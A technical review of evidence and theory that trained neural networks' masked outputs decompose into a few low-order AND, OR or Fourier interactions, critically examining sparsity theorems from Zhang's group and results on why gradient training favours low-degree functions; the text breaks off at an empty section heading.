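# Evidence that trained neural networks compute through sparse low-order interactions

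## What the claim says and how interactions are defined

A trained neural network maps an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, to a number, such as a score for the label "positive review". Researchers can study that mapping without looking inside the network by hiding parts of an input, running the network again and recording how the number changes. Several groups have done this and report that, for a given input, the score behaves almost like a sum of a few terms, each of which depends on only a handful of the input's parts. Researchers call these terms interactions.

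The claim matters to explainable AI, which tries to explain a network's outputs in terms people can check. A modern network has millions or billions of parameters, and a ten-word sentence has 1,024 versions, depending on which words are hidden. If a few dozen interactions reproduced the network's score on all these versions, a person could read the list. Most of the measurements come from two groups. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University works with interactions that behave like a logical AND or OR. A group based mainly at UC Berkeley works with Fourier terms, which depend on whether an even or odd number of units is visible.

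### Masked states and the value function

Every definition starts from one input to one trained network. The researcher divides the input into n units, such as the words of a sentence, the sentences of an article, or the patches of an image. The researcher then either leaves each unit visible or replaces it with a baseline, a stand-in meant to carry no information, such as the mask token in some language models' vocabularies. Each choice of visible units produces one masked state, so n units allow 2^n of them. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", which has six words and so 64 masked states. Ten units give 1,024 states, and a thousand give about 10^301, which is too many to enumerate.

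The baseline depends on the type of data. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, replace a word's embedding (the vector that represents it inside the network) with a fixed vector. For images, they overwrite a patch's values in an early layer, and for three-dimensional objects, they move the points of a masked part to the object's centre. In their image experiments, they select ten blocks from a grid of twenty-five and leave the other fifteen visible throughout, so "the input" in this literature can mean only a selected part, with the rest kept as fixed context.

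The value function v(S) is the network's output, as a single number, when only the units in the set S are visible. For classifiers, *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses the log odds of the correct class, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability the network gives that class. Zhang and co-authors likewise use the log odds of the next word. A generated answer has many words, so Kang and colleagues score how much probability the network still assigns to its original answer when parts of the prompt are missing.

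For example, suppose "never" and "fails" are the only two units in the sentence about acting, and the other four words stay in place. The value function then consists of four outputs, each a score for positive sentiment. Suppose the score is 0 with both words masked, −1 with only "never" visible, −2 with only "fails" visible and 2 with both visible. These numbers are invented, but Kang and colleagues report that masking "never" does turn their network's score for this sentence from positive to negative.

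| Set of words | Output when only these are visible | AND effect | OR effect | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | – | – | −0.25 |
| "never" | −1 | −1 | 4 | −0.75 |
| "fails" | −2 | −2 | 3 | −0.25 |
| both | 2 | 5 | −5 | 1.25 |

### AND and OR interactions

An AND interaction over a set S adds its effect to the output only when every unit in S is visible. Mask any one of them and the effect disappears. Its size is

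I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} [v(T) − v(∅)],

where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, |S| is the number of units in S, and v(∅) is the output with everything masked. The number |S| is the interaction's order. For a single unit the formula gives the change that unit makes on its own. For a pair it gives v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(∅), the part of the joint change that the two separate changes leave unexplained. Larger sets follow the same rule, and *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) describes the result as the irreducible effect of the set once its smaller subsets have had their share.

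In the example, "never" has an AND effect of −1, "fails" has −2, and the pair has 2 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 5. Each word alone lowers the score, but with both present the score is 5 higher than their separate effects would predict, as one would expect from a double negative.

The economist John Harsanyi introduced the formula in 1963 for cooperative games, in which players form coalitions and each coalition has a worth. A coalition's "dividend" is the surplus it creates beyond what the smaller coalitions inside it create. When the players are input units and the worth is the network's output, the dividend is the AND interaction. Ren and co-authors credit Harsanyi and describe their paper as part of a programme of more than fifteen papers by the same group.

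Word-by-word explanations lose information that dividends keep. The Shapley value, the basis of the popular explanation method SHAP, splits every dividend equally among the units in its set. "Never" then receives −1 + 2.5 = 1.5 and "fails" receives −2 + 2.5 = 0.5, so both words get positive scores. These scores are correct as averages, but a reader can't tell from them that either word alone makes the review worse. Kang and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that score units one at a time.

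Whether two inputs interact also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose two words each add 2 to the log odds, starting from 0, with no interaction on that scale. The probability is 0.50 with neither word, 0.88 with either one and 0.98 with both, so on the probability scale the pair has an AND effect of −0.28. A statement that two units interact is therefore always relative to a particular output and how it is measured.

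OR interactions entered the programme with Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (a DNN is a deep neural network). Their example is a review that calls a film "boring and disappointing". Either word is enough to signal a bad review, and the effect vanishes only when both are masked. AND terms can express this, though clumsily, since an OR over m units takes 2^m − 1 of them. Li and Zhang therefore give it a term of its own, which adds its effect when at least one unit in S is visible:

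I_or(S) = −Σ_{L⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|L|} v(N∖L), for non-empty S,

where N is the set of all units and N∖L is what remains visible after masking L. Apart from the sign, this is the AND formula run backwards from the full input. In the example, masking "never" costs 4 (the score falls from 2 to −2) and masking "fails" costs 3. Masking both costs only 2, where separate costs would have added up to 7, and the difference is the pair's OR effect of −5. The AND list describes two harmful words that rescue each other; the OR list describes two helpful words whose contributions overlap. Both lists reproduce the same four numbers exactly.

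Li and Zhang combine the two kinds of interaction. They split the value function into an AND part and an OR part, and search for the split with the smallest total absolute effect. Many splits fit the outputs exactly, because there are now about twice as many coefficients as outputs. In the two-word case, the AND list totals 8 in absolute effect and the OR list 12. Two mixtures each total 6. One has −1 on "fails", −1 on the OR of both words and 4 on the AND of both, and the other has 1 on "never", −2 on the OR and 3 on the AND. The split with the smallest total therefore need not be unique.

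Zhang and co-authors (2026) also loosen the requirement, allowing the sum to miss any masked output by up to 2% of the average gap between the outputs for a fully visible and a fully masked input. They acknowledge that a search that penalises total effect and tolerates small errors will favour short lists, then ask whether the lists are short in practice. This is still worth testing, because no penalty can produce a short and accurate list for a function that does not have one.

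### Fourier terms and R²

The Berkeley group describes the same value function in a different set of building blocks. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, define the Fourier coefficient of a set T as

F(T) = 2^{−n} Σ_S (−1)^{|S∩T|} v(S),

and recover the outputs with v(S) = Σ_T (−1)^{|S∩T|} F(T). Here |S∩T| counts how many units of T are visible. The term contributes +F(T) when that count is even and −F(T) when it is odd. The number of units in T is the term's degree.

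An AND term over k units is active in only one of every 2^k masked states, whereas a Fourier term contributes to all of them. The coefficient of the empty set is the average output, which is −0.25 in the example. The other coefficients are −0.75 for "never", −0.25 for "fails" and 1.25 for the pair. When both words are visible, the two single-word terms change sign and the pair term does not, so the output is −0.25 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 2. Papers differ on whether S lists the visible units or the masked ones. Switching between these conventions reverses the sign of every odd-degree coefficient without changing any magnitudes.

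This method comes from the analysis of Boolean functions, a branch of theoretical computer science, and O'Donnell (2021) explains it in a textbook. It is useful here because the Fourier terms are orthogonal, meaning that the product of two different terms averages to zero over all masked states. The variance of the output over these states therefore equals the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out the empty set. In the example, the variance is 2.1875. The pair term accounts for 71% of it, "never" for 26% and "fails" for 3%.

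Those shares lead directly to the usual measure of how well a shortened list works. Let v̂ be the output that the shortened list predicts and v̄ the average output. Then

R² = 1 − Σ_S (v̂(S) − v(S))² / Σ_S (v(S) − v̄)².

An R² of 1 means the list reproduces the output perfectly over the chosen masked states, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average. Both groups report R², usually calling it faithfulness or fidelity. In the example, dropping the Fourier term for "fails" leaves R² at 0.97, while dropping the pair term leaves it at 0.29.

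AND terms do worse under the same treatment because they overlap. If one deletes the pair effect of 5 and keeps −1 and −2, the prediction for the full sentence is −3 instead of 2, and R² falls to −1.86, far worse than guessing a constant. Refitting the two remaining effects and a constant by least squares raises R² to 0.29. Kang and colleagues say they chose the Fourier basis for a related reason. An earlier method of theirs searched for AND terms and failed in practice because the overlap between terms amplified noise.

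R² depends on which masked states enter the sum, as well as on the formula. With ten units, researchers can run all 1,024 masked states. With hundreds, they draw a sample. Kang and colleagues test on 10,000 random masks for each input, and Butler and colleagues on 1,000. Uniform random masks hide about half the units, so for a 400-word review, nearly every test text is missing roughly 200 words. A high R² over such masks shows that predictions are accurate for heavily damaged text, but they could still be poor for a review missing only two or three words.

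### Universal matching is an identity

In its papers, the Shanghai group presents sparsity together with a second property it calls universal matching. Universal matching means that for every set S of visible units, the output equals v(∅) plus the sum of all AND effects I(T) with T inside S. Ren and co-authors state this as their first theorem. Zhang and co-authors call the explanation faithful on the basis of the AND-OR version, which holds up to the chosen tolerance.

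We can prove the theorem in a few lines by writing each I(T) in terms of the outputs and collecting the coefficients of the output for one subset L of S. If S has k more units than L, these coefficients add up to the alternating sum of binomial coefficients, 1 − k + k(k−1)/2 − …, which equals (1 − 1)^k. This is 0 when k is positive and 1 when L is S itself, so every output cancels except the one for S.

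This argument uses no facts about networks, their training or their data, so it would hold even if v were a table of random numbers. Ten units produce 1,024 outputs, and the theorem rewrites them as 1,023 AND effects and one constant. The Fourier expansion is exact for the same reason. *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016), which applied the expansion to the theory of deep networks, notes that the full finite sum involves no approximation, and *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) notes that the 2^n outputs uniquely determine the 2^n coefficients.

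Ren and co-authors stress that Harsanyi's dividend is the only quantity with the matching property, which is correct if the output is written as a sum of AND terms. Li and Zhang prove the same uniqueness for OR terms. A network's outputs therefore determine the coefficients within each form but give no reason to prefer one form over another.

Sparsity is different, because most functions do not have it. If a table for ten units is filled with independent random numbers, an AND effect over k units combines 2^k entries with plus and minus signs. Its typical size therefore grows with the square root of 2^k and reaches 32 times the size of a single entry at order ten. Ren and co-authors make this calculation for random noise in a network's output, and list it among the cases where sparsity fails. The Fourier coefficients of the random table are all about equally large, so terms of degree one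 and two would carry about 5% of the variance on average, and terms of degree four to six about two thirds. If a trained network's outputs are very different from this random table, that is a finding about the network, the task, or what masking does to inputs. The group has tried to prove that sparsity follows from certain conditions on how the average output responds to masking.

Researchers call an interaction salient when its absolute effect exceeds a threshold they choose. Ren and co-authors use 5% of the largest effect in several experiments. Counting salient interactions is not enough to establish sparsity, because the output on a full ten-unit input is the sum of all 1,023 effects, and a thousand effects of 0.01 each would total 10 if they had the same sign. Testing sparsity therefore requires discarding the small effects and measuring how well the rest reproduce the outputs.

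### Few terms, low order and mechanism

The phrase "the network encodes sparse interactions" can carry three separate claims, and papers in this area often slide from one to the next.

The sparsity claim is that a few terms reproduce the value function closely, and the low-order claim is that each of those terms involves few units. Butler and colleagues define a function as sparse when most coefficients are near zero, and as low-degree when the large coefficients belong to sets much smaller than n. A function can have either property without the other. A password check that responds only when all ten characters are right is a single AND interaction of order ten, so it is as sparse as a function can be but has the highest possible order. A score in which every pair of words matters equally has no interactions above order two, yet it needs 45 terms for ten words and 499,500 for a thousand.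 Changing the basis from AND interactions to Fourier terms also affects the two properties differently. If no AND interaction exceeds order d, then no Fourier term exceeds degree d, but the number of terms can change enormously.

The mechanism claim is that the network computes its output using these interactions. For example, somewhere in its computation it would detect "never" together with "fails" and add 5. Zhang and co-authors come close to this claim when they write that AND and OR interactions can be regarded as "primitive inference patterns encoded by the ANN" (artificial neural network).

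Masked outputs alone cannot establish that a network computes through interactions. By the identity above, two systems with the same outputs on every masked state have the same AND effects and Fourier coefficients, even if they compute those outputs differently. In the two-word example, a four-row lookup table would yield the same values as a language model (−1, −2 and 5), but the table only stores outputs and does not detect a double negative.

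The researchers qualify their headline claims in places. Butler and colleagues treat "what combinations of inputs matter?" as a separate question that comes before how the model computes with those inputs. Zhang and co-authors concede that AND-OR interactions are not the only possible representation and that their explanation is not fully equivalent to the function the network models. Ren and co-authors write that it is "still hard to say that the interaction is the ultimate explanation".

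The Shanghai group nevertheless argues for reading more into the interactions, because the same ones tend to recur across inputs of one category and across separately trained networks, whereas individual neurons, it says, do not carry over in that way. Such recurrence would make it unlikely that the lists of interactions are accidents of a single network. But it would also be expected if separately trained networks had learned similar input–output functions through different internal computations. Anyone who holds that a network computes through AND interactions also still needs a reason to prefer −1, −2 and 5 to the equally exact 4, 3 and −5.

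## Proofs that sparsity follows from how outputs respond to masking

The matching identity holds for any table of numbers, so it cannot explain why a trained network's list of interactions should be short. Ren and colleagues look for the explanation in the average output at each level of masking. A ten-word input has 1,024 masked outputs but only 11 such averages, one for each number of visible words from zero to ten. Their theorem, published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024, bounds the number of salient AND interactions by assuming that very high orders are absent and making assumptions about how these averages rise. In August 2026 Zhang and colleagues dropped the assumption about high orders. Both arguments also depend on how far positive and negative interactions cancel, which the averages do not determine.

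### Three assumptions

Let u(S) = v(S) − v(∅) be the output's rise above its fully masked value, and let ū(m) be the average of u(S) over all sets of m visible units.

Ren and colleagues first assume that no AND interaction involves more than M units, where M is smaller than n. They argue that an AND over 100 words would vanish if any one word were masked, and that such a brittle pattern would be a sign of overfitting. They also state a stronger assumption for smooth functions, that all derivatives of the output beyond the M-th are zero, but the proof needs only the weaker one.

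The next condition is monotonicity, which means that ū(m) never falls as m rises. This condition applies only to the average, so revealing one misleading word may still lower the score in a particular masked state.

Finally, they put a floor under the decline. Whenever m′ ≤ m,

ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p ū(m),

for some positive constant p. With p = 1, an input with half its units visible must keep on average at least half of the full rise. With p = 1.18 it must keep 44%, and with p = 10 about a thousandth. A small p therefore describes a network whose confidence degrades gently.

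The authors assume all three properties rather than deriving them from the architecture or from training, and then check them on real models. They write that sparsity comes from tasks that require "smooth inference on masked/occluded samples".

### From averages to a count

Let A(k) be the sum of all order-k effects, signs included. A particular set of k units lies inside a random set of m visible units with probability C(m,k)/C(n,k), where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging the matching identity over all sets of size m therefore gives

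ū(m) = Σ_k [C(m,k)/C(n,k)] A(k), with k running from 1 to M.

With ten units, for example, each pair contributes its whole effect when all ten are visible and an average of two ninths of it when only five are visible.

Monotonicity and the floor bound the left-hand side. Setting m′ = 1 in the floor gives 0 ≤ ū(m) ≤ m^p ū(1) at every level of masking, which limits the values the M unknown sums can take. The theorem expresses each A(k) as ū(1) times a polynomial-like expression in n, whose leading term is at most n^(p+δ). The correction δ also has an upper limit, but that limit depends on the coefficients of the same expression and can be large when they nearly cancel.

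When M stays fixed and n grows, the sums grow no faster than a constant times n^p. This is restrictive because a thousand units contain 166 million triples, while 1,000^1.18 is about 3,500.

A small sum does not mean few terms, however, since large positive and negative effects may cancel. Ren and colleagues measure this with a cancellation ratio for each order:

η(k) = Σ I(S) / Σ |I(S)|, summing over all sets S of k units.

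The ratio is 1 when every effect is positive, −1 when every effect is negative and 0 when they cancel exactly. If R(k) is the number of order-k interactions with an absolute effect of at least τ, the second theorem states that

R(k) ≤ |A(k)| / (τ |η(k)|).

By the definition of η(k), |A(k)| divided by |η(k)| equals the total absolute effect of order k, so the bound is this total divided by the threshold. For example, if the total is 10, at most 20 effects can have a size of at least 0.5. This is true of every function, including a table of random numbers. The bound is informative only if the total is small, and the assumptions about averages don't guarantee that because they restrict A(k) but not η(k).

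All three assumptions can hold even when every pair of units is as salient as any single unit, as an artificial example shows. Suppose each of 100 units adds 1 to the output, and so do 2,510 of the 4,950 pairs, while the other 2,440 pairs subtract 1. There are no interactions above order two, the averages rise steadily, and the floor holds with p of about 1.4. The cancellation ratio η for pairs is 70/4,950, or 0.014. Ren and colleagues treat near-cancellation as a separate case and write that the number of salient interactions still stays far below the number of possible sets unless η is exponentially small. That is wrong at low orders, since a ratio of 0.014 is small enough here for every possible pair to be salient.

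Finding η requires computing every interaction, and anyone who has done that can count the salient ones directly. Ren and colleagues correctly point out that a modest sample of masks at each level is enough to estimate the averages and p. They also write that the theory guarantees sparsity without computing the interactions, but that would require knowing η from some other source.

### Checks on three language models

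Ren and colleagues tested the assumptions on OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, using the first 1,000 passages of SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs for reading-comprehension tests. They cut each passage just before a meaningful word, at least 30 words in, and had the model predict that word. They chose ten content words as the units to mask and left the rest of the passage visible. The salience threshold was 5% of the largest effect.

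| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs with monotonic averages | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Average p | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Salient AND interactions, average | 28.7 | 50.5 | 30.1 |
| Upper bound, average | 197.8 | 293.2 | 184.2 |
| Salient, monotonic inputs only | 29.1 | 50.7 | 30.2 |
| Salient, non-monotonic inputs only | 42.7 | 79.7 | 65.9 |

Across inputs, p was about 0.9 to 1.5. The number of salient interactions varies considerably between passages. In the examples that Ren and colleagues print, OPT-1.3B's prediction of "playoff" in a report on the Carolina Panthers involves 8 salient interactions, against a bound of 65. Aquila-7B's prediction of "defeated" in a passage about Super Bowl 50 involves 46, against a bound of 168. A small network trained on tabular data about television news had 54 on average, against a bound of 229, with a threshold of 10%.

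The monotonicity figures describe a selected set of inputs. The authors discarded passages for which the model predicted a function word such as "the", and passages in which revealing all ten words raised the log odds by less than 1, 2 or 3, depending on the model. The log odds therefore rise overall for every remaining input, which makes a steady rise along the way more likely. The results support monotonicity for confident predictions of content words, but not for a language model's predictions in general.

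The arithmetic above guarantees that the real counts stay within the bounds, so comparing them tests nothing, but the size of the bounds is informative. At a threshold of 5%, each bound equals 20 times the ratio of the total absolute effect to the largest single effect. That ratio is about 10 for OPT-1.3B, 15 for LLaMA-7B and 9 for Aquila-7B. A table of independent random numbers for ten units would give roughly 100 or more. The language models' effects are therefore concentrated, but this is a measured result that does not follow from the averages.

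The theory does not cover non-monotonic inputs, and these have more salient interactions, as one would expect from the theory. But they still have only 43 to 80 out of 1,024, so something besides monotonicity must be keeping the number low. The paper acknowledges that these inputs are sparse too, and suggests that the averages fail to rise because the models are not fully trained on such diverse text.

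Ren and colleagues also adjust the masked outputs before computing interactions, which affects all these counts. Because the AND formula amplifies noise, they let each masked output shift by up to 4% of the gap between the fully visible and fully masked outputs, and choose the shifts that make the total effect smallest. The evidence for the cap on order is a set of plots in which high-order effects are close to zero. Those plots use outputs adjusted in this way and split into AND and OR parts.

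### Functions with dense interactions

Ren and colleagues list five situations in which sparsity fails. Besides random noise, whose amplification at high orders breaks the cap, they are:

- **An output that depends on whether the number of visible units is odd or even.** If it is +1 for odd and −1 for even, every AND interaction of order k has an absolute effect of 2^k, which is 1,024 at order ten. The averages alternate, so monotonicity fails. The same output is a single Fourier term.
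- **An OR over many units.** The authors' example is a network that recognises sky from any one of many blue patches. Written as AND terms, this one rule becomes a very long list. They suggest treating it as a single concept and removing it before computing the rest.
- **A periodic output**, such as the sine of the sum of the visible units' values. It breaks both monotonicity and the cap on order.
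- **A task that needs every unit**, such as judging whether a string of ten binary digits contains an odd number of ones.

They trained a small network on the last of these tasks, with 1,000 random strings, until it classified all of them correctly. Its p was between 9.9 and 19.7. At n = 10, even the lower value makes n^p about 8 billion, so the theorem places no useful limit on the number of interactions, since only 1,023 are possible. The experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training can learn parity on larger inputs.

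Each case violates at least one assumption, but the OR case nearly satisfies them all. A slightly modified version with ten units outputs 0 when every unit is masked, 1 when one to five are visible, and 1 + 1/126 when six or more are. The extra 1/126 exactly cancels the order-ten AND interaction, so the function meets the cap with M = 9, the value Ren and colleagues use in their checks. Its averages never fall, and the floor holds for any p above 0.05. Yet the other 1,022 AND interactions all have absolute effects between 0.55 and 1. Those of the same order share a sign, so they do not cancel one another. The three assumptions therefore do not imply sparsity when M is close to n.

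This example is dense because the output saturates. One visible unit produces nearly all of it, and further units add almost nothing. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), from the same Shanghai group, found a related effect in a trained network. They studied KataGo, an open-source Go program that has beaten top human players. They used the log odds of a win for White as the value function and five white and five black stones as the units, and they masked a stone by taking it off the board.

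Most of the salient interactions they extracted were of high order, contrary to the cap. They attribute this to training games in which both sides have similar numbers of stones. Once masking has left one colour well ahead, the score barely changes. Even so, 80–85% of the effects were negligible, so a network can violate the cap and still have a fairly short list of salient interactions. To obtain simpler patterns, they subtracted a learned correction for each level of imbalance between the colours and described an extra penalty on orders six to ten. This makes the interactions easier to teach to Go players, but the interactions then describe a corrected score instead of the one KataGo computes.

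### The 2026 version

Zhang and colleagues work with AND and OR interactions together and impose two criteria. Monotonicity stays. A smoothness criterion replaces both the cap on order and the floor. Writing v̄(k) for the average output with k visible units, it requires

|v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| ≤ C/n

for some constant C. The left-hand side is the change in the average gain from one newly revealed unit to the next. If the output rises from 0 to 1 over n units, the average gain is 1/n, so C = 1 lets the gain change by as much as its own average size at each step. The authors report that both criteria hold for most inputs to the image, language and three-dimensional object models they tested. For image networks they merged 25 blocks into 13 units so that they could run all 8,192 masked states.

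Their upper bound on the number of salient interactions is

U = M/(ηε).

Here ε is both the salience threshold and the largest error allowed on any masked state. Let A_and(k) and A_or(k) be the summed effects of the order-k AND and OR terms. M, previously the highest order, is now the smallest value of Σ_k (|A_and(k)| + |A_or(k)|) among all choices of these sums that reproduce every average v̄(k) to within ε. An AND over k units is active in the fraction of masked states already given, C(m,k)/C(n,k), and an OR over k units in a fraction 1 − C(n−m,k)/C(n,k). Finding M for ten units is therefore a small optimisation over twenty sums. The ratio η now pools all orders, dividing the total of the absolute order sums by the total absolute effect of the individual interactions.

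This clearly improves on the 2024 argument in one respect, because it allows high-order interactions and describes a large OR with one term instead of hundreds. For example, a single OR over ten units describes the two-step function above, because the function's second step of 0.008 falls within the paper's 2% tolerance.

Zhang and colleagues derive the formula for U, but they do not prove a limit on M for every network that meets the criteria. For each combination of n, C and ε, they draw 10,000 sequences of averages uniformly from those that satisfy monotonicity and smoothness, compute M for each, and report the 95th percentile. One sampled sequence in twenty has a larger M, and trained networks may not produce averages that resemble uniform draws. The percentile is therefore useful for judging typical sizes of M, but not as a worst-case bound.

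They measure η and say that they have not derived its distribution. It exceeds 0.1 for over 96.6% of inputs on language models, with an average of 0.376, and for over 86.9% on image networks, with an average of 0.247. These values are large enough to make the bound meaningful, though not especially tight. When all units are visible, every AND and OR term is active, so the order sums must add up to the full output within ε. If that output is 1 and ε is 0.02, M is at least 0.98. U is then at least 130 at the language models' average η, 198 at the image networks' average and 490 at η = 0.1, out of 2,046 possible terms. The counts they observe, between about 10 and 79 depending on the model, are well below even these minimum values of U.

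U also limits the number of salient terms only if the order sums used in η are the ones that attain the minimum M. A list extracted from a network may match all the network's outputs but have larger order sums, and it could then contain more than M/(ηε) salient terms.

As in 2024, averages do not detect effects that cancel. Adding 5 to the effect of one pair of words and subtracting 5 from another changes no average, so both criteria hold exactly as before even though two interactions have grown. The pooled η can also be reasonable when there is heavy cancellation at high orders. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. The interactions that disappeared early in fine-tuning tended to be of high order, with roughly equal positive and negative effects,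 and similar ones appeared later. The order sums would miss these interactions. The same paper cites the 2024 theorem as proof that a network has relatively few interactions, without mentioning the dependence on η.

### Small effects that add up

The 2024 bound limits only the number of salient effects, so many small ones could still add up. Ren and colleagues reply in an appendix that most of the discarded effects are exactly zero. An interaction combines up to 1,024 outputs with plus and minus signs, and they consider it unrealistic for these to leave a tiny remainder by chance. But smooth functions leave such remainders even without a coincidence. If the output is e^(0.1m) when m of ten units are visible, the AND effects are about 0.105 for single units, 0.011 for pairs and 0.0012 for triples. Each triple is below the 5% threshold, but the 120 triples add up to 0.14, more than the effect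 of any single unit. Ren and colleagues also describe the effects below the threshold as falling off roughly exponentially, which fits small remainders better than exact zeros.

The 2026 paper requires the AND–OR model to come within ε of the network on every masked state, but this does not close the gap. The requirement applies to the complete model, including all the terms too small to count as salient, and the error may exceed ε once those terms are deleted. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues show that the small terms are dispensable by keeping only the 100 largest terms and a constant and still fitting the outputs closely.

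A limit on the total absolute effect does guarantee that a short list of terms can approximate the output, by a standard sampling argument. Let the total be B, draw K terms at random with probabilities proportional to their absolute effects, and give each a weight of B/K with its original sign. The expected squared error on any masked state is then at most B²/K. With an output of 1, M close to 1 and η = 0.376, B is about 2.7. Some list of 100 terms therefore has a typical error of 0.27 or less, but guaranteeing 0.02 this way would take about 18,000 terms, far more than the 2,046 that exist. Monotonic, smooth averages and moderate cancellation require much less sparsity than the networks in these experiments show.

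## Why training favours low-degree functions

The theorems from Zhang's group assume that a trained network's average output responds to masking in a particular way, but they do not explain why training should produce such networks. Theorists have studied that question in a simpler setting, where each input is a row of bits with values +1 and −1 and the network learns a function of the whole row. In this setting, the Fourier term for bits 1, 2 and 3 is the product x₁x₂x₃, also known as a parity. Most of the results suggest that training favours low-degree functions, though for several reasons and with large exceptions.

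### Networks with random weights

Even before training, some networks are more likely to compute simple functions than complex ones. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) drew up to ten billion random weight settings for a small network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 units and a yes-or-no output. A few functions came up repeatedly. Seven bits give 128 inputs and about 3 × 10^38 possible functions, so the sample would almost certainly contain no repeats if all functions were equally likely. The curve the researchers fitted to the frequencies implies probabilities spanning 39 orders of magnitude.

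The frequent functions were simple mainly in the sense that a compression algorithm could shorten their table of 128 outputs. A function can be simple in this sense without having low degree. For example, the parity of all seven bits has a very short description but the highest possible degree.

Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, supplied the link to degree. When the layers of a fully connected network are infinitely wide, random weights produce a random sum of Fourier terms, and the expected squared coefficient of a term depends only on its degree k. Call it μ_k. With d bits there are C(d,k) terms of degree k, so together they hold a share

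C(d,k) μ_k / Σ_i C(d,i) μ_i

of the function's average squared size. For a network like the one above, with ReLU units (which output zero for negative values and pass positive ones on), degree zero alone holds more than 80%. A typical random network of this kind is therefore almost constant, which accounts for much of its apparent simplicity.

Some other networks lack this preference. When Yang and Salman replaced the ReLU units with smooth S-shaped ones and increased the spread of the random weights, none of 10,000 sampled functions appeared twice. In a version with 32 layers, all terms of odd degree had the same expected size and those of even degree vanished. On seven bits, this puts 11% of the total on degree one and 55% on degree three, because there are 7 single bits and 35 triples. Yang and Salman prove that, for any fully connected network, μ_k never rises along the even degrees or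 along the odd ones. But the 32-layer network also satisfies this theorem, so the theorem guarantees very little about how strongly a network favours low degrees.

For very wide networks, the same method describes training. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error in a degree-k term by 1 − 2αμ_k, where α is the learning rate and μ_k now comes from a related calculation. μ_k shrinks roughly as d^(−k), where d is the number of input bits. With 128 bits, a degree-three term should therefore take about 16,000 times as many steps as a degree-one term, ignoring constants that depend on the architecture, including its depth. In experiments on 128 bits, the best depth rose with the degree of the target, and going deeper made the results worse.

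### Climbing from one term to the next

Networks of ordinary width can also discover during training which bits matter, so learning one term can help them learn the next. In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) trained a five-layer network on each of two functions of 30 bits, using identical settings. One was the single product x₁x₂⋯x₁₀, and the other was a "staircase" ending in the same product, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly but made no progress on the single product. As it learned the staircase, its Fourier coefficients grew in order of degree, lowest first.

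The smaller pair, the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and the lone product x₁x₂x₃, shows why. A hidden unit's weight on x₁, w₁, grows at a rate proportional to the average over inputs of the target times x₁ times the slope of the unit's response. All weights start near zero, so the slope is nearly the same for every input, and the staircase's x₁ term pushes w₁ up immediately. The x₁x₂ term pushes w₂ with a strength proportional to w₁, so it takes effect once w₁ has grown. The x₁x₂x₃ term likewise takes effect on w₃ once w₁ and w₂ have grown. With the lone product, w₁ grows at a rate proportional to w₂w₃, w₂ at a rate proportional to w₁w₃, and w₃ at a rate proportional to w₁w₂. In a network with d inputs, the weights typically start at about 1/√d, so each of these pushes is about 1/d as strong as the push from a single-bit term.

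*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) turned this into a condition on the target. Its Fourier terms must have an ordering in which each term adds at most one new bit. The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ meets the condition, although it jumps from degree one to degree four, because the earlier terms already contain all four bits. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ fails because x₂ and x₃ first appear in the same term. Two-layer networks with many hidden units and small training steps can learn a target from a number of examples proportional to d only if it meets this condition. Meeting it is also sufficient, except for rare choices of coefficients such as those in x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, where a symmetry between the bits blocks learning. Methods that train only a linear layer on fixed features need on the order of d³ examples for both three-bit targets.

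In a simulation, a network with 100 input bits and 100 hidden units learned the terms of a four-step staircase function one after another. Researchers have looked for a similar order in networks trained on real data by measuring interactions during training.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the idea to larger jumps. They conjectured that training time grows as d^max(L,2), where d is the number of input bits and L, the "leap", is the largest number of new bits the network must learn at once. With 100 bits, this gives about 10,000 for the three-step staircase and a million for the lone product. They proved a version of this for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs, under extra technical assumptions about training.

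So in these results gradient training favours small leaps more than low degree as such, and this matters for AND interactions. An AND over k bits is the product of the factors (1 + x_i)/2, which expands to include every Fourier term on those bits, each with coefficient 2^(−k). A ten-unit AND therefore has the highest possible order for ten units but also a complete staircase of lower-order terms below it. It is hard to learn because it is active on only one random input in 1,024, so a network that omits it is still right on almost every input.

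### Inputs that training never covers

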